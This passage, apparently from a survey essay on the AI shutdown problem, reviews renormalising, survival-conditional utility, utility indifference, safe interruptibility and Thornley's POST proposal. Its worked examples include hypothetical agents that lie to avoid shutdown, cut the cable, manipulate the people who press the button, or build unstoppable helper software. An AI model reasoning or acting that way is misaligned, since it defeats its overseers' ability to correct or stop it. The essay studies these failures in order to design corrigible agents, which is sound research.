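| Renormalising | 2, in effect | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter point out that the worst-continuation value must be higher than 2/3, because this environment has no reward of 0. The lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every missing step, and the value is 4/3 by the formula above. Renormalising removes the chance of an ending, so the agent collects 2 at every step and the same formula gives a value of 2.

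The choice changes when d passes 1/2, although neither action's reward has changed. An agent that renormalises would choose action 2 even if that action had a 99 percent chance of ending the history each time, because the agent counts only the cases in which the reward arrives.

Under the worst-continuation rule, the agent's choice can depend on a reward that it will never receive. Suppose we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, though neither action ever gives it. The worst continuation now gives 0 at every missing step, so the value of action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent goes back to action 1. The worst continuation may also be one that the agent's own behaviour would never produce. An agent that always chooses action 2 would receive 2 at each missing step if its history went on, but the rule still assigns those steps the lowest possible reward.

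Suppose the help-desk program's designer defines utility only for ten-step histories and scores a shorter history as if it had continued in the worst possible way. Telling the truth now then counts as four honest answers followed by six imaginary lies, while lying now leads to nine honest answers and one lie. With one point per honest answer, telling the truth scores 4 and lying scores 9. With minus one point per lie, the scores are −6 and −1. If the score is the share of honest answers, they are 0.4 and 0.9. The program therefore lies to avoid shutdown under all three scoring rules, including the two that had led it to tell the truth.

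Renormalising has the opposite effect. If telling the truth leads to shutdown with probability 0.9, the program ignores those cases and compares ten honest answers with nine, so it tells the truth under all three rules. If telling the truth is certain to lead to shutdown, no probability remains to scale up, and the program again has no defined value for telling the truth.

Wyeth and Hutter's case for the Choquet integral is partly technical. For suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate its value ever more closely from below, whereas under the death interpretation this can fail when some rewards are negative. They do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a philosophical justification for some form of renormalising instead. If a break does mean death, a designer still needs to know what the steps after death are worth.

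### Whether the dead have a welfare of zero

Philosophers have argued about a human version of this question: if death harms the person who dies, when does the harm occur? While the person is alive, death has not happened yet, and afterwards there is nobody to be badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), revised in July 2026, still treats the timing as a puzzle for anyone who thinks that death harms its victim. In *Well-Being and Death*, Ben Bradley, one of the two philosophers behind the theory of cancelled desires, holds that death is bad for people after they die, at the times when they would otherwise have been living well. They can be worse off at those times only if they have some level of welfare then, which Bradley says is zero.

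Bradley's best argument imagines that an anvil is about to hit a man called Kris. It will either kill him at once or leave him in a coma for ten years, after which he will die. It seems reasonable for Kris not to care which happens. Bradley thinks this makes sense only if the two futures have the same value for Kris, so if ten years in a coma are worth zero, ten years of being dead must be worth zero too.

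In reply, the philosopher Luper (2009), in a review of *Well-being and Death* that shares the book's title, distinguishes the value of a period for someone from that person's welfare during it. Whether dead or in a coma, Kris experiences nothing good or bad in those ten years, so the goods and evils add up to 0. That explains his indifference between the two without giving a dead man a level of welfare. The goods and evils in the life of a shoe also add up to 0, though a shoe has no welfare.

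Bradley agrees about the shoe, but says that a person, unlike a shoe, is the sort of thing that can be well or badly off at some time. Luper objects that people are also the sort of thing that can have a temperature, yet before they exist and after they are gone they have no temperature, rather than a temperature of zero. Luper proposes that someone has a welfare level only while they have the capacity for good or bad experiences or other goods and evils. People keep that capacity while asleep or in a reversible coma, but lose it when they die.

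Neil Feit gives another argument that the dead have a welfare of zero. Since Michael Jackson died, he has felt neither pleasure nor pain. If a living person's welfare is zero when they feel neither, Feit argues, the same should hold for Jackson. Carlson and Johansson (2017) reply in *Well-Being without Being?* that the inference may work for the living only because they exist. Other scales support their reply. Jackson no longer has any money or debts, but it would be odd to say that his wealth is now zero, which would make him poorer than most Americans and richer than some. They find one exception, popularity, which is arguably zero for a dead person about whom nobody has any feelings, but they doubt that it resembles welfare in the relevant way.

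Carlson and Johansson also show that zero is a natural score only on some theories of what makes a life go well. Suppose a good life requires friendship and knowledge, and a person with neither is badly off. Someone who does not exist has no friends and knows nothing. If lacking these things counts the same for the non-existent as for the living, then the non-existent are badly off. Carlson and Johansson call this absurd. The same issue arises for the help-desk program. If its designer penalises it for every question it leaves unanswered, it is unclear whether the penalties continue after it is switched off.

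Luper, Carlson and Johansson seem to have the better case about the nature of welfare, because it is hard to find another scale of this kind on which things that no longer exist have a position. But Luper's reply to the anvil argument suggests that the dispute often doesn't affect choices. An agent that adds up the goods and evils in its history gets the same total whether it scores the missing steps as zero or leaves them out.

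Whether a period counts as having zero welfare or no welfare level affects a person's average. Bradley defended the view that the dead have zero welfare partly by joking that "if there's one thing non-existent objects are good at, it's lacking properties" (quoted in Bramble 2014, *Whole-Life Welfarism*). A living person can have zero welfare just by lacking anything good or bad at the time, so the dead should easily have zero welfare too. Bramble doubts the claim about the living. He imagines a man called Rip, whose very happy childhood and very happy adulthood are separated by a long period of unconsciousness. Suppose Rip has forty happy years at a level of 10 and sixty unconscious years. His average is 4 if the unconscious years count as zero, and 10 if they have no level. Bramble finds 10 more plausible. He compares welfare to a radio, where turning the volume down to zero leaves no sound,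 not a sound with a volume of zero.

Scoring the help-desk program by its share of honest answers raises this issue. Telling the truth and stopping early scored 4/4 because the rule left out the six missing steps. If those steps counted as zeros, the score would be 4/10, and the program would lie to stay on.

### Comparing lives with no life

In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, the philosopher Ralf Bader extends the idea that non-existence has no value to whole populations. He holds that happiness can make the world better only if it is better for someone. An outcome can be better for someone, he argues, only if that person has a life in both of the outcomes being compared, and a person who never exists has no life in one of them. A missing life also has no features that could make it good or bad. So existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, and it can't be equally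 good either.

Bader allows a complete ranking of same-sized populations by total welfare, even if they contain different people. Populations of different sizes are not comparable. For example, a population of two people at welfare levels 5 and 7 is better than one of two people at levels 5 and 6, but neither is better than, worse than or as good as a population of three.

One could object that a happy life is at least good for the person who has it, which is a reason to create it. Bader answers that an option's goodness favours it only by providing more reason than the alternative does, and that this comparison is meaningless if the alternative has no defined value. If the same holds for a program's history, the fact that six further honest answers would be good favours neither giving them nor a shutdown with no defined value.

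However, Bader's argument implies only that an empty life, one with no time in it, is incomparable with other lives. For the help-desk program, that would mean never being switched on. The argument doesn't apply to lives that merely end early. Someone who dies at forty has had a life, and we can compare it with the eighty-year life they might have had. Bader himself accepts that extra time can make a life better. To extend his conclusion to shutdown after step 4, one would have to treat each step as if it were a separate person, and nothing in his argument supports that. An engineer can still use the structure of Bader's view without accepting his argument. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), for example, proposes agents with no preference between histories of different lengths.

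A ranking with gaps also needs a different rule for choosing, because there may be no option at least as good as every other. Bader accepts that his ranking cannot support the usual rule of picking such an option. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) examines rules that Bader added in an unpublished manuscript for choosing between populations of different sizes. Under these rules, there is no more reason to choose the smallest population than a larger one. But anyone who chooses a population larger than the smallest should avoid any that another such population dominates. For example, a population of two dominates a population of three if it is at least as good as every pair of people from the three and better than some pair. The same method can show that the larger population dominates the smaller one.

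Nebel objects that these rules allow too much in some cases. One such case is a choice between a world of ten billion people with excellent lives and a world in which the same people, along with 90 billion others, suffer agony for fifty years so that a vast number of further people can have lives barely worth living. If that number is large enough, the rules permit the second world.

His other objection is that a rule meant only to fill a gap can make irrelevant facts matter. Suppose a woman can have no children, two or three, and all of them would have a welfare of 10. Everyone else who has ever lived is also at 10, except the ancient Egyptians. If the Egyptians were at 9, the population with three children dominates the population with two, because leaving out one of the Egyptians from the larger population gives a better set of people than the smaller one, and leaving out anyone else gives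 an equally good set. If the Egyptians were at 11, the population with two children dominates instead. So if the woman has children, whether she should have two or three depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither number is better on Bader's ranking itself.

The help-desk program had the same problem under the share rule, when a lie at step 1 gave it a reason to keep running and improve its record. Nebel's remedy is to consider only the people whom the choice affects, and he argues that average welfare then serves the same purpose more simply than Bader's rules. The equivalent for the program is to count only the answers still to come. A program that lied at step 1 would then compare three honest answers out of three with nine out of nine. Both are 100%, so an early shutdown would not lower its share. But if the librarian offers to switch it off immediately, there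 are no answers to count, so the average is undefined and the program again needs another rule to decide whether to object.

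## Making utility conditional on survival

A designer who wants to avoid such gaps can give every history a utility and then change the calculation so that the chance of survival no longer affects the result. This survival-conditional utility either counts only the cases in which the agent survives or cancels the effect of the chance of survival. Ideally, the help-desk program would then try neither to prevent its shutdown nor to cause it, and would otherwise work as usual. Researchers have tried at least four ways of doing this.

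### Counting only the cases in which the agent survives

The simplest way is to rank each action a by the average utility of the histories in which the agent survives:

E[U | alive; a] = Σ P(h; a) × U(h) ÷ Σ P(h; a),

where both sums cover only those histories. This looks like the conditional wish to act well if one acts at all, turned into a formula. It also spares the designer from choosing a stopping score. If the librarian tosses a coin every night to decide whether to switch the program off, and nothing the program does affects the coin, the coin has no influence on its choices. It would pay nothing to prevent the toss.

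Making utility conditional on survival causes trouble when the program can choose the outcomes in which it dies. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to go well, which is worth 10, or badly, which is worth 2. If the program survives either way, its expected utility given survival is 6. If it arranges to delete itself whenever the day goes badly, its expected utility given survival rises to 10, because only the good day counts. An agent that assigned death a utility of zero would expect only 5 from this arrangement and would turn it down.

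The program gains by dying on any day worth less than the average of the others, even if that day is pleasant and better than death. With three equally likely days worth 10, 8 and 3, the average is 7. Dying on the worst day raises it to 9, and dying on the middle one as well raises it to 10. The program would die on every day but the best even if the best had a one-in-a-million chance, because the formula leaves out the probability of survival.

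The formula differs from a conditional wish in how it treats cancelled cases. Calling off one bet leaves the others as they were. But if the program deletes itself on a bad day, the formula transfers that day's probability to the good day, so the deletion raises the plan's score.

The "quantum suicide" argument has the same structure. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Someone could buy a lottery ticket, let a quantum measurement decide the draw, and connect a device that kills them instantly if they lose. According to the argument, they can only experience branches in which they are alive, so they should expect to find themselves rich. But the device creates no extra winning branches. It only kills the person in the losing ones, where they would otherwise have had an ordinary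 life, and leaves their family grieving. Anyone who values those lives has a reason not to connect the device. An agent that maximises E[U | alive] has no such reason, and would connect it even in a universe with a single history, where it would almost certainly die.

A designer could forbid the program to delete itself, but the program could get much the same result by neglecting repairs that it would need only on bad days. Renormalising, which led an agent to take deadly risks in Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, is a step-by-step version of making utility conditional on survival.

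### Dividing by the chance of survival

A commenter on Thornley's theorems about shutdown suggested a different correction. Suppose that for each period somebody chooses a probability p that the agent will shut down. The designer divides the agent's utility for that period by 1 − p, the chance that it is still running. Survival becomes rarer as p rises, but counts for more, and the two effects cancel:

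(1 − p) × U/(1 − p) = U.

The probability p can come as close to 1 as anyone likes but can't reach it, since the formula would then divide by zero.

The correction removes the help-desk program's reason to lobby for a lower probability of being switched off. Suppose the program can give an answer worth 1 today or spend the day preparing one worth 1.5 tomorrow, and the library will switch it off overnight with a probability of one half. Without the correction, tomorrow's answer has an expected value of 0.75, so the program answers today. With it, tomorrow's answer counts as 3 and has an expected value of 1.5, so the program prepares. If the library raised the probability to three quarters, the answer would count as 6 and its expected value would still be 1.5.

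The program may still have a reason to cut the cable. If a single period has a utility of 1 and the announced chance of shutdown is one half, the utility counts as 2. Complying then gives the program an even chance of collecting 2, for an expected utility of 1, while blocking the shutdown gives it 2 for certain. Without the correction, it would have compared 1/2 with 1, and doubling both numbers doesn't change which is larger.

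Scaling can even make resistance worse. Suppose the designer also subtracts 5 points, which the correction does not scale, if the program touches the cable. When the announced chance of shutdown is one half, blocking gains 1 point but loses 5, so the program complies. When the announced chance is 99.9 percent, the utility counts as 1,000. Complying is still worth 1, but blocking is now worth 995. The program's incentive to resist therefore grows with the announced chance of shutdown. Without scaling, blocking could never have gained it more than 1 point, which is less than the penalty.

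The designer could instead base the scale on the chance of survival that results from the program's own choice. If the program cuts the cable, its survival is certain, the scale drops to 1, and blocking is worth 1, the same as complying. Any small drawback to cutting the cable then makes complying the better choice. But dividing by the actual chance of survival is how one calculates a conditional expectation, so the problem of the good and bad days returns. A program that deletes itself on bad days survives half the time, so its good days count as 20 instead of 10, and its expected utility is again 10 instead of 6.

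### Compensating the agent for being stopped

A designer can add to the agent's utility when people stop it, instead of multiplying that utility. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it has turned against humanity. A sufficiently intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

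Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, worked this out in their model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and a second function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. A fixed bonus for shutting down would have to match exactly what the agent could earn by continuing, and that amount changes. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose by stopping, so it starts to protect itself. One whose prospects have collapsed would rather have the bonus. The correction f therefore depends on the agent's first action, a₁:

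- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a₁), where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to try to get the button pressed.

In the help-desk example, suppose somebody presses the button with probability 0.9 after a true answer and 0.1 after a lie. If nobody presses it, the truth leads to ten honest answers and the lie to nine. Shutting down on request earns 1. After a true answer, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10. After a lie, f is 9 − 1 = 8, so a press is worth 1 + 8 = 9. The truth is therefore worth 10 and the lie 9, whatever the chances of a press, so the program tells the truth. Once somebody has pressed the button, f is fixed,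 so the program does best to shut down.

Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press. But the proof also shows that each first action is worth E[U_N | no press; a₁], which is the formula for surviving agents with "no press" in place of "alive". So before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will.

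Making utility conditional on survival has the same fault. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. When the coin lands tails, the agent receives compensation of 10, as though the coin had landed heads.

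This is harmless enough with a coin and an arm. But an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to causing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button. It also has a reason to dismantle anything that would press the button after good news. If it knew that people would shut it down on seeing something it regards as a success, it would have a reason to change those people.

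Soares and colleagues think this fault may be fixable. The agent confuses what tends to be true when nobody presses the button with what would have happened if nobody had pressed it, and calculating utility from what would have happened might avoid the error. They are less hopeful about fixing another fault, the agent's lack of incentive to keep its shutdown behaviour working.

Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that obeys the shutdown command takes slightly longer to write. If the machines keep running after the shutdown button is pressed, U_S imposes an enormous penalty.

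| Software | Normal utility | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the shutdown command | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the shutdown command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes software that ignores the command. The second part of f cancels the whole penalty, however large it is. Such an agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make its helpers or successors stoppable. Soares and colleagues see a conflict here between two of their requirements, because an agent can't both act exactly like a normal agent until the button is pressed and spend effort beforehand on being easy to shut down.

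The size of the compensation also depends on the point from which the agent calculates it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey examined a naive version that gives the agent the utility it would expect to receive from the moment it reaches the button. The agent may then still prefer a route that avoids the button. Carey suggested instead giving the agent the utility it would have expected to receive by avoiding shutdown.

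### Calculating the compensation after the press

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) has the agent calculate the compensation only after somebody has pressed the button. The compensation is the utility the agent would have gained from its actual situation by carrying on as normal, minus what it would gain by obeying. An agent that has lost the coin toss has poor prospects by then, so its compensation is 0 instead of 10. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching. The agent might still build the arm, but not if doing so lowered its utility even slightly.

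Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of the sixth step, but it can give up one car in ten to lobby for a later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. With compensation, it made petrol cars for six steps and electric ones afterwards, at every level of influence Holtman reports.

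Holtman attributes part of the earlier negative result to the model used by Soares and colleagues. In that model, the utility function lies outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman's agent has its reward function inside the world, so it has a reason to protect that function, including the part that governs its behavior after someone presses the shutdown button.

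Compensation alone did not make the agent look after equipment it would need later. In one simulation, a fault was going to disable electric car production at step 10. The agent could have prevented this by making one fewer car at step 3, but it didn't. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an obedient agent in the same situation could not reach a minimum score. With the penalty, the agent prevented the fault. It had also been indifferent between two designs for a second petrol assembly line, and now chose the one that would respond to a stop signal.

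The penalty covers only what the shutdown reward measures. If the second line made petrol engines instead of whole cars, the agent would have no added incentive to make it stoppable, because the reward counts only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their helpers anyway, since their own plans may change. This is plausible for helpers that might get in the agent's way, but the agent has less reason to control a helper whose work it will always want.

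Other simulations turned up odder behaviour:

- The agent ignored the coming press when it made investments. In one run it spent the last step before the press improving its petrol line, which it then never used.
- A magical cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted its compensation rule, and the agent accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it held out for about 5,000.
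- The agent could raise its compensation by building a device to sabotage any purely obedient agent that took its place. No such agent exists in the factory, but the device lowers the imagined earnings that the formula subtracts. Holtman fixed this by giving the imagined agent the same reward function as the real one, so that the device could not tell them apart.

Holtman proved that, under certain conditions, the agent obeys the button and otherwise works normally. The main condition is that nothing in the world gets the agent to change its reward function. The proof does not rule out every kind of manipulation. In later work, Holtman notes that an agent that provably met all the listed requirements could still lobby people for other reasons.

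### Ignoring interruptions while learning

An agent that learns from experience can come to avoid being stopped even if its designer never gave it a reason to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the robot earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay inside and sort boxes, although its designer wanted it to fetch them.

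Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the robot's training data is likely to introduce a bias as well. If people step in mainly when the robot is about to drop something, the remaining runs will make carrying look safer than it is.

They instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. The robot goes indoors as if it had decided to, and its task stays the same. They call a learning method safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the agent learns to act as well as it could if no one would ever interrupt it again.

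Their example has two rooms. In room 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or go to room 2 for a reward of 1. In room 2, it can earn another 1 by going back, unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth nothing. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, moving back and forth is worth 2 and staying in room 1 is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time the agent is in room 2, moving back and forth is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions will stay in room 1.

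Two standard learning methods handle forced actions differently. Q-learning estimates a move's value from the best action available afterwards, whether or not the agent takes it. A forced action in room 2 therefore doesn't lower its estimate of the room, and the agent keeps moving back and forth. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, even if it is forced, so the agent learns to avoid room 2. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. They also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to learn after an interruption from the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take.

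These proofs require enough exploration, so early in training an interruption must sometimes fail to take effect, though the chance that it works can rise towards certainty. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense. They left open whether the same is true of policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly and includes common methods of training chatbots with rewards. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at the same time.

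An interruption here is a pause. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and a permanent shutdown breaks that assumption. An agent should also plan for some interruptions instead of ignoring them. If the library switches its program off every night at two, the program shouldn't resist, but it should avoid starting a long search at five to two. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

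### A learner that has only ever survived

Some learners come to ignore death without being designed to, because no agent observes its own death. In Theorem 10, Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with the safe one produced by renormalising it. The agent's belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe one, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it.

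For example, suppose an agent starts out assigning equal probability to a safe world and one with a 10 percent chance of death at every step. If it is still alive after ten steps, it should give the risky world a probability of about 26 percent. After fifty steps, the figure is about half a percent.

The agent's reasoning is sound, because survival is more likely in the safe world. But suppose a thousand such agents live in the risky world. About five will survive fifty steps, and all five will be almost certain that they are safe. The other 995 received better evidence when they died, but could not use it. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

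Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death tends towards zero along the path it actually follows, even if the true chance does not. The proof relies on the particular starting beliefs that define AIXI, so the theorem does not cover every agent that learns in this way. It also does not cover actions the agent avoids. An agent becomes sure that a risk can't kill it only by taking that risk and surviving, so an AIXI that never jumps off a cliff may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

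AIXI therefore ends up making much the same predictions, on the path it follows, as an agent designed to leave death out of its calculations. The help-desk program might come to give little weight to the risk of shutdown in this way, if it had survived fifty weekly reviews and predicted that it would survive the next. But it would give equally little weight to the risk of running its server too hot.

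### When the agent can influence its own survival

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, state the condition under which it is safe to ignore an event. They call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. An agent that acts as if an unriggable event Z were impossible behaves exactly like one that receives a fixed reward c whenever Z happens. The second agent maximises

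c × P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z],

where R is its ordinary reward. If it can't change P(Z), it can improve only the last factor, which is what the first agent maximises.

If Z is the agent's death, c is a stopping score. When the agent cannot affect the probability of its death, as with the librarian's nightly coin toss, every fixed stopping score leads to the same choices as E[U | alive]. When the agent can affect it, the choice of c matters. For the program, deleting itself on bad days was worth 5 with c = 0 and 10 when utility was conditioned on survival.

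Most of the faults above arise because the agent can influence the event its utility is conditional on. It can die on bad days, cut the cable after the scale is set, or press the button after losing a toss. Thornley's rule Neutrality+, which compares options separately for each length of history, has a related problem, because surviving for a long time can be evidence of having gained power.

The same problem arises in cases that don't involve death. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses points if a spot check finds a wrong decision and gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns it about 0.5 points per customer. Giving them to everybody earns 0.99, so the robot does that.

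One of their remedies is to base the reward on an event the robot can't influence, such as whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot then serves only people it believes to be adults. Similarly, the help-desk program's utility could depend on whether the librarian would have switched it off if it had answered truthfully and left the cable alone, which the program can't change by lying or cutting the cable.

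But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't suit people who want real control over an agent, because the program would respond to a hypothetical button press rather than the actual one. If the librarian presses the button only because of something the program has done, the program has no reason to stop.

The neglect of shutdown equipment has a different cause, and would remain even if the program could not influence the button. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever switch it off has no reason to resist shutdown or to check that the button works.

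## Training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives

The corrections to utility described so far all assume that an agent can rank any two histories, even when one is longer than the other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks much of the difficulty of shutdown comes from this assumption. He proposes training agents that rank histories of the same length but have no preference between histories of different lengths.

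### Why ordinary preferences are rarely neutral

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one.

According to the first theorem, the agent will try to prevent the button being pressed if it prefers the future in which it keeps running, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the future in which it shuts down. The proof needs six conditions, most of them mild. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of whatever it likes better. A more debatable condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button itself and cares only about the consequences.

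The second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which rules out preferential gaps. An agent with no preference between a short history and a long one must then be indifferent between them, so slightly improving the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

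Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its history can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either case. Between two histories of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short history with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, because each short history can tie with only one long history.

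The help-desk program with the no-lies goal avoids this result because it ranks all honest histories equally. But suppose its designer also wants clear answers and has it rank honest histories by the average clarity of their answers. It will then prefer four clear answers to ten muddled ones, and it will prefer the longer history if that one has the clearer answers. It is neutral between a shorter and a longer honest history only when their averages are exactly equal.

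The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. Suppose the fact-discovering agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step, and does not care whether a step with no discoveries comes before shutdown. It will then give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Designers could make the agent impatient, but that would also make it worse at any work that takes time.

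One could instead train the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only some kinds of tampering. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button could still talk them out of pressing it, build a decoy button or get another agent to stand in the way. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

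### Whether being asked changes the preference

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. An AI agent's preference could likewise depend on whether someone has made a request.

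Thorstad thinks a shutdown request could change the agent's preference in two ways. First, it gives the agent evidence. People who ask for a shutdown may have noticed a danger, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may then prefer to stop. The remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* works this way. Second, the request becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about what people want may not be indifferent between complying with the request and defying it. If it isn't, it violates the condition that it doesn't mind tampering with the button.

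He disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He grants that AI systems won't always do what people want. But he thinks an agent would have to be far less concerned with people than this implies to cause a catastrophe after they had emphatically told it to stop.

Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show this. Still, a request changes an agent's preference only if it bears on something the agent cares about. If the help-desk program wants only to give as many honest answers as possible, it learns from the librarian's request that she is about to use the switch, but learns nothing about whether its answers are honest. A request also has no effect until someone makes it, so an agent that expects one can hide whatever would prompt it. We can't infer from the dog's obedience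 whether an agent would do that.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. He proposes that agents have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

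Thornley illustrates preferential gaps with ice cream. Someone may prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between either of them and pistachio. Most people's gaps have limits. Thornley, for example, would choose pistachio over mint with raisins. A POST-agent's gaps, like those in Bader's ranking of populations, have no limits, so no improvement to a long history can make the agent prefer it to a short one.

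With this kind of preference, the help-desk program would choose ten honest answers over nine honest answers and a lie, and four honest answers over three honest answers and a lie. But it would choose at random between four honest answers and ten.

POST doesn't require the agent to have good goals. Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips, and he argues that even this agent would let people shut it down. He regards POST as a further line of defence in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it dislike resisting shutdown.

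### How the lack of preference prevents resistance

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because an agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths of life. Resistance can fail, and people may change their minds about shutting the agent down. Whatever it does, a competent agent will give every possible length at least a tiny probability, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. So the agent always chooses between gambles that cover the same lengths.

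The next step relies on the principle that an agent with no preference between the possible results of such a gamble won't pay to make some of them more likely. For example, if a shop spins a wheel to decide the flavour of your free ice cream, and you have no preference between the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents this principle, since paying for a change that nobody wants wastes the user's money.

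Together with POST, the principle implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, meaning that the agent never shifts probability between lengths by choosing an option that is worse than the alternative at some length and better at none.

In Thornley's example, the paperclip agent will run for either one or two steps. Resisting shutdown makes two steps much more likely but uses up the resources needed to make one paperclip.

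| Option | Chance of one step | Paperclips in one step | Chance of two steps | Paperclips in two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the agent runs for one step, and 3 rather than 2 if it runs for two, so the neutral agent allows it.

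The help-desk program faces a similar choice if a true answer makes shutdown after step 4 very likely but not certain, and a lie makes it very unlikely. Suppose each honest answer scores a point. If the program stops early, telling the truth scores 4 and lying scores 3. If it runs for all ten steps, telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores 9. A neutral program therefore tells the truth, although the same scoring rule led an ordinary program to lie. Neither the stopping score nor a constant added for each step affects the neutral program's choice, because it compares only histories of equal length.

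Having no preference between longer and shorter lives rules out resisting shutdown only when resisting has some drawback for the agent. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could spend on its goal instead.

### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality leaves many everyday choices open. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can either put $1 in its user's account now (Exploit) or put in nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running (Invest). Either way, there is a 1 percent chance that the agent shuts down before the next step. If it does, Exploit yields $1 and Invest yields nothing. If it doesn't, Invest yields $3 and Exploit yields $1. Neither option is at least as good as the other for both lengths of life, so Neutrality doesn't determine which to choose.

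Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some further conditions. The agent works out the expected utility of an option at each length, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

Σ uₗ(Xₗ),

where Xₗ is option X given that the history has length l, and uₗ measures utility at that length. Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The chance of shutdown does not appear in the formula. The agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. Such a person could still save for next year but would see no point in trying to live longer.

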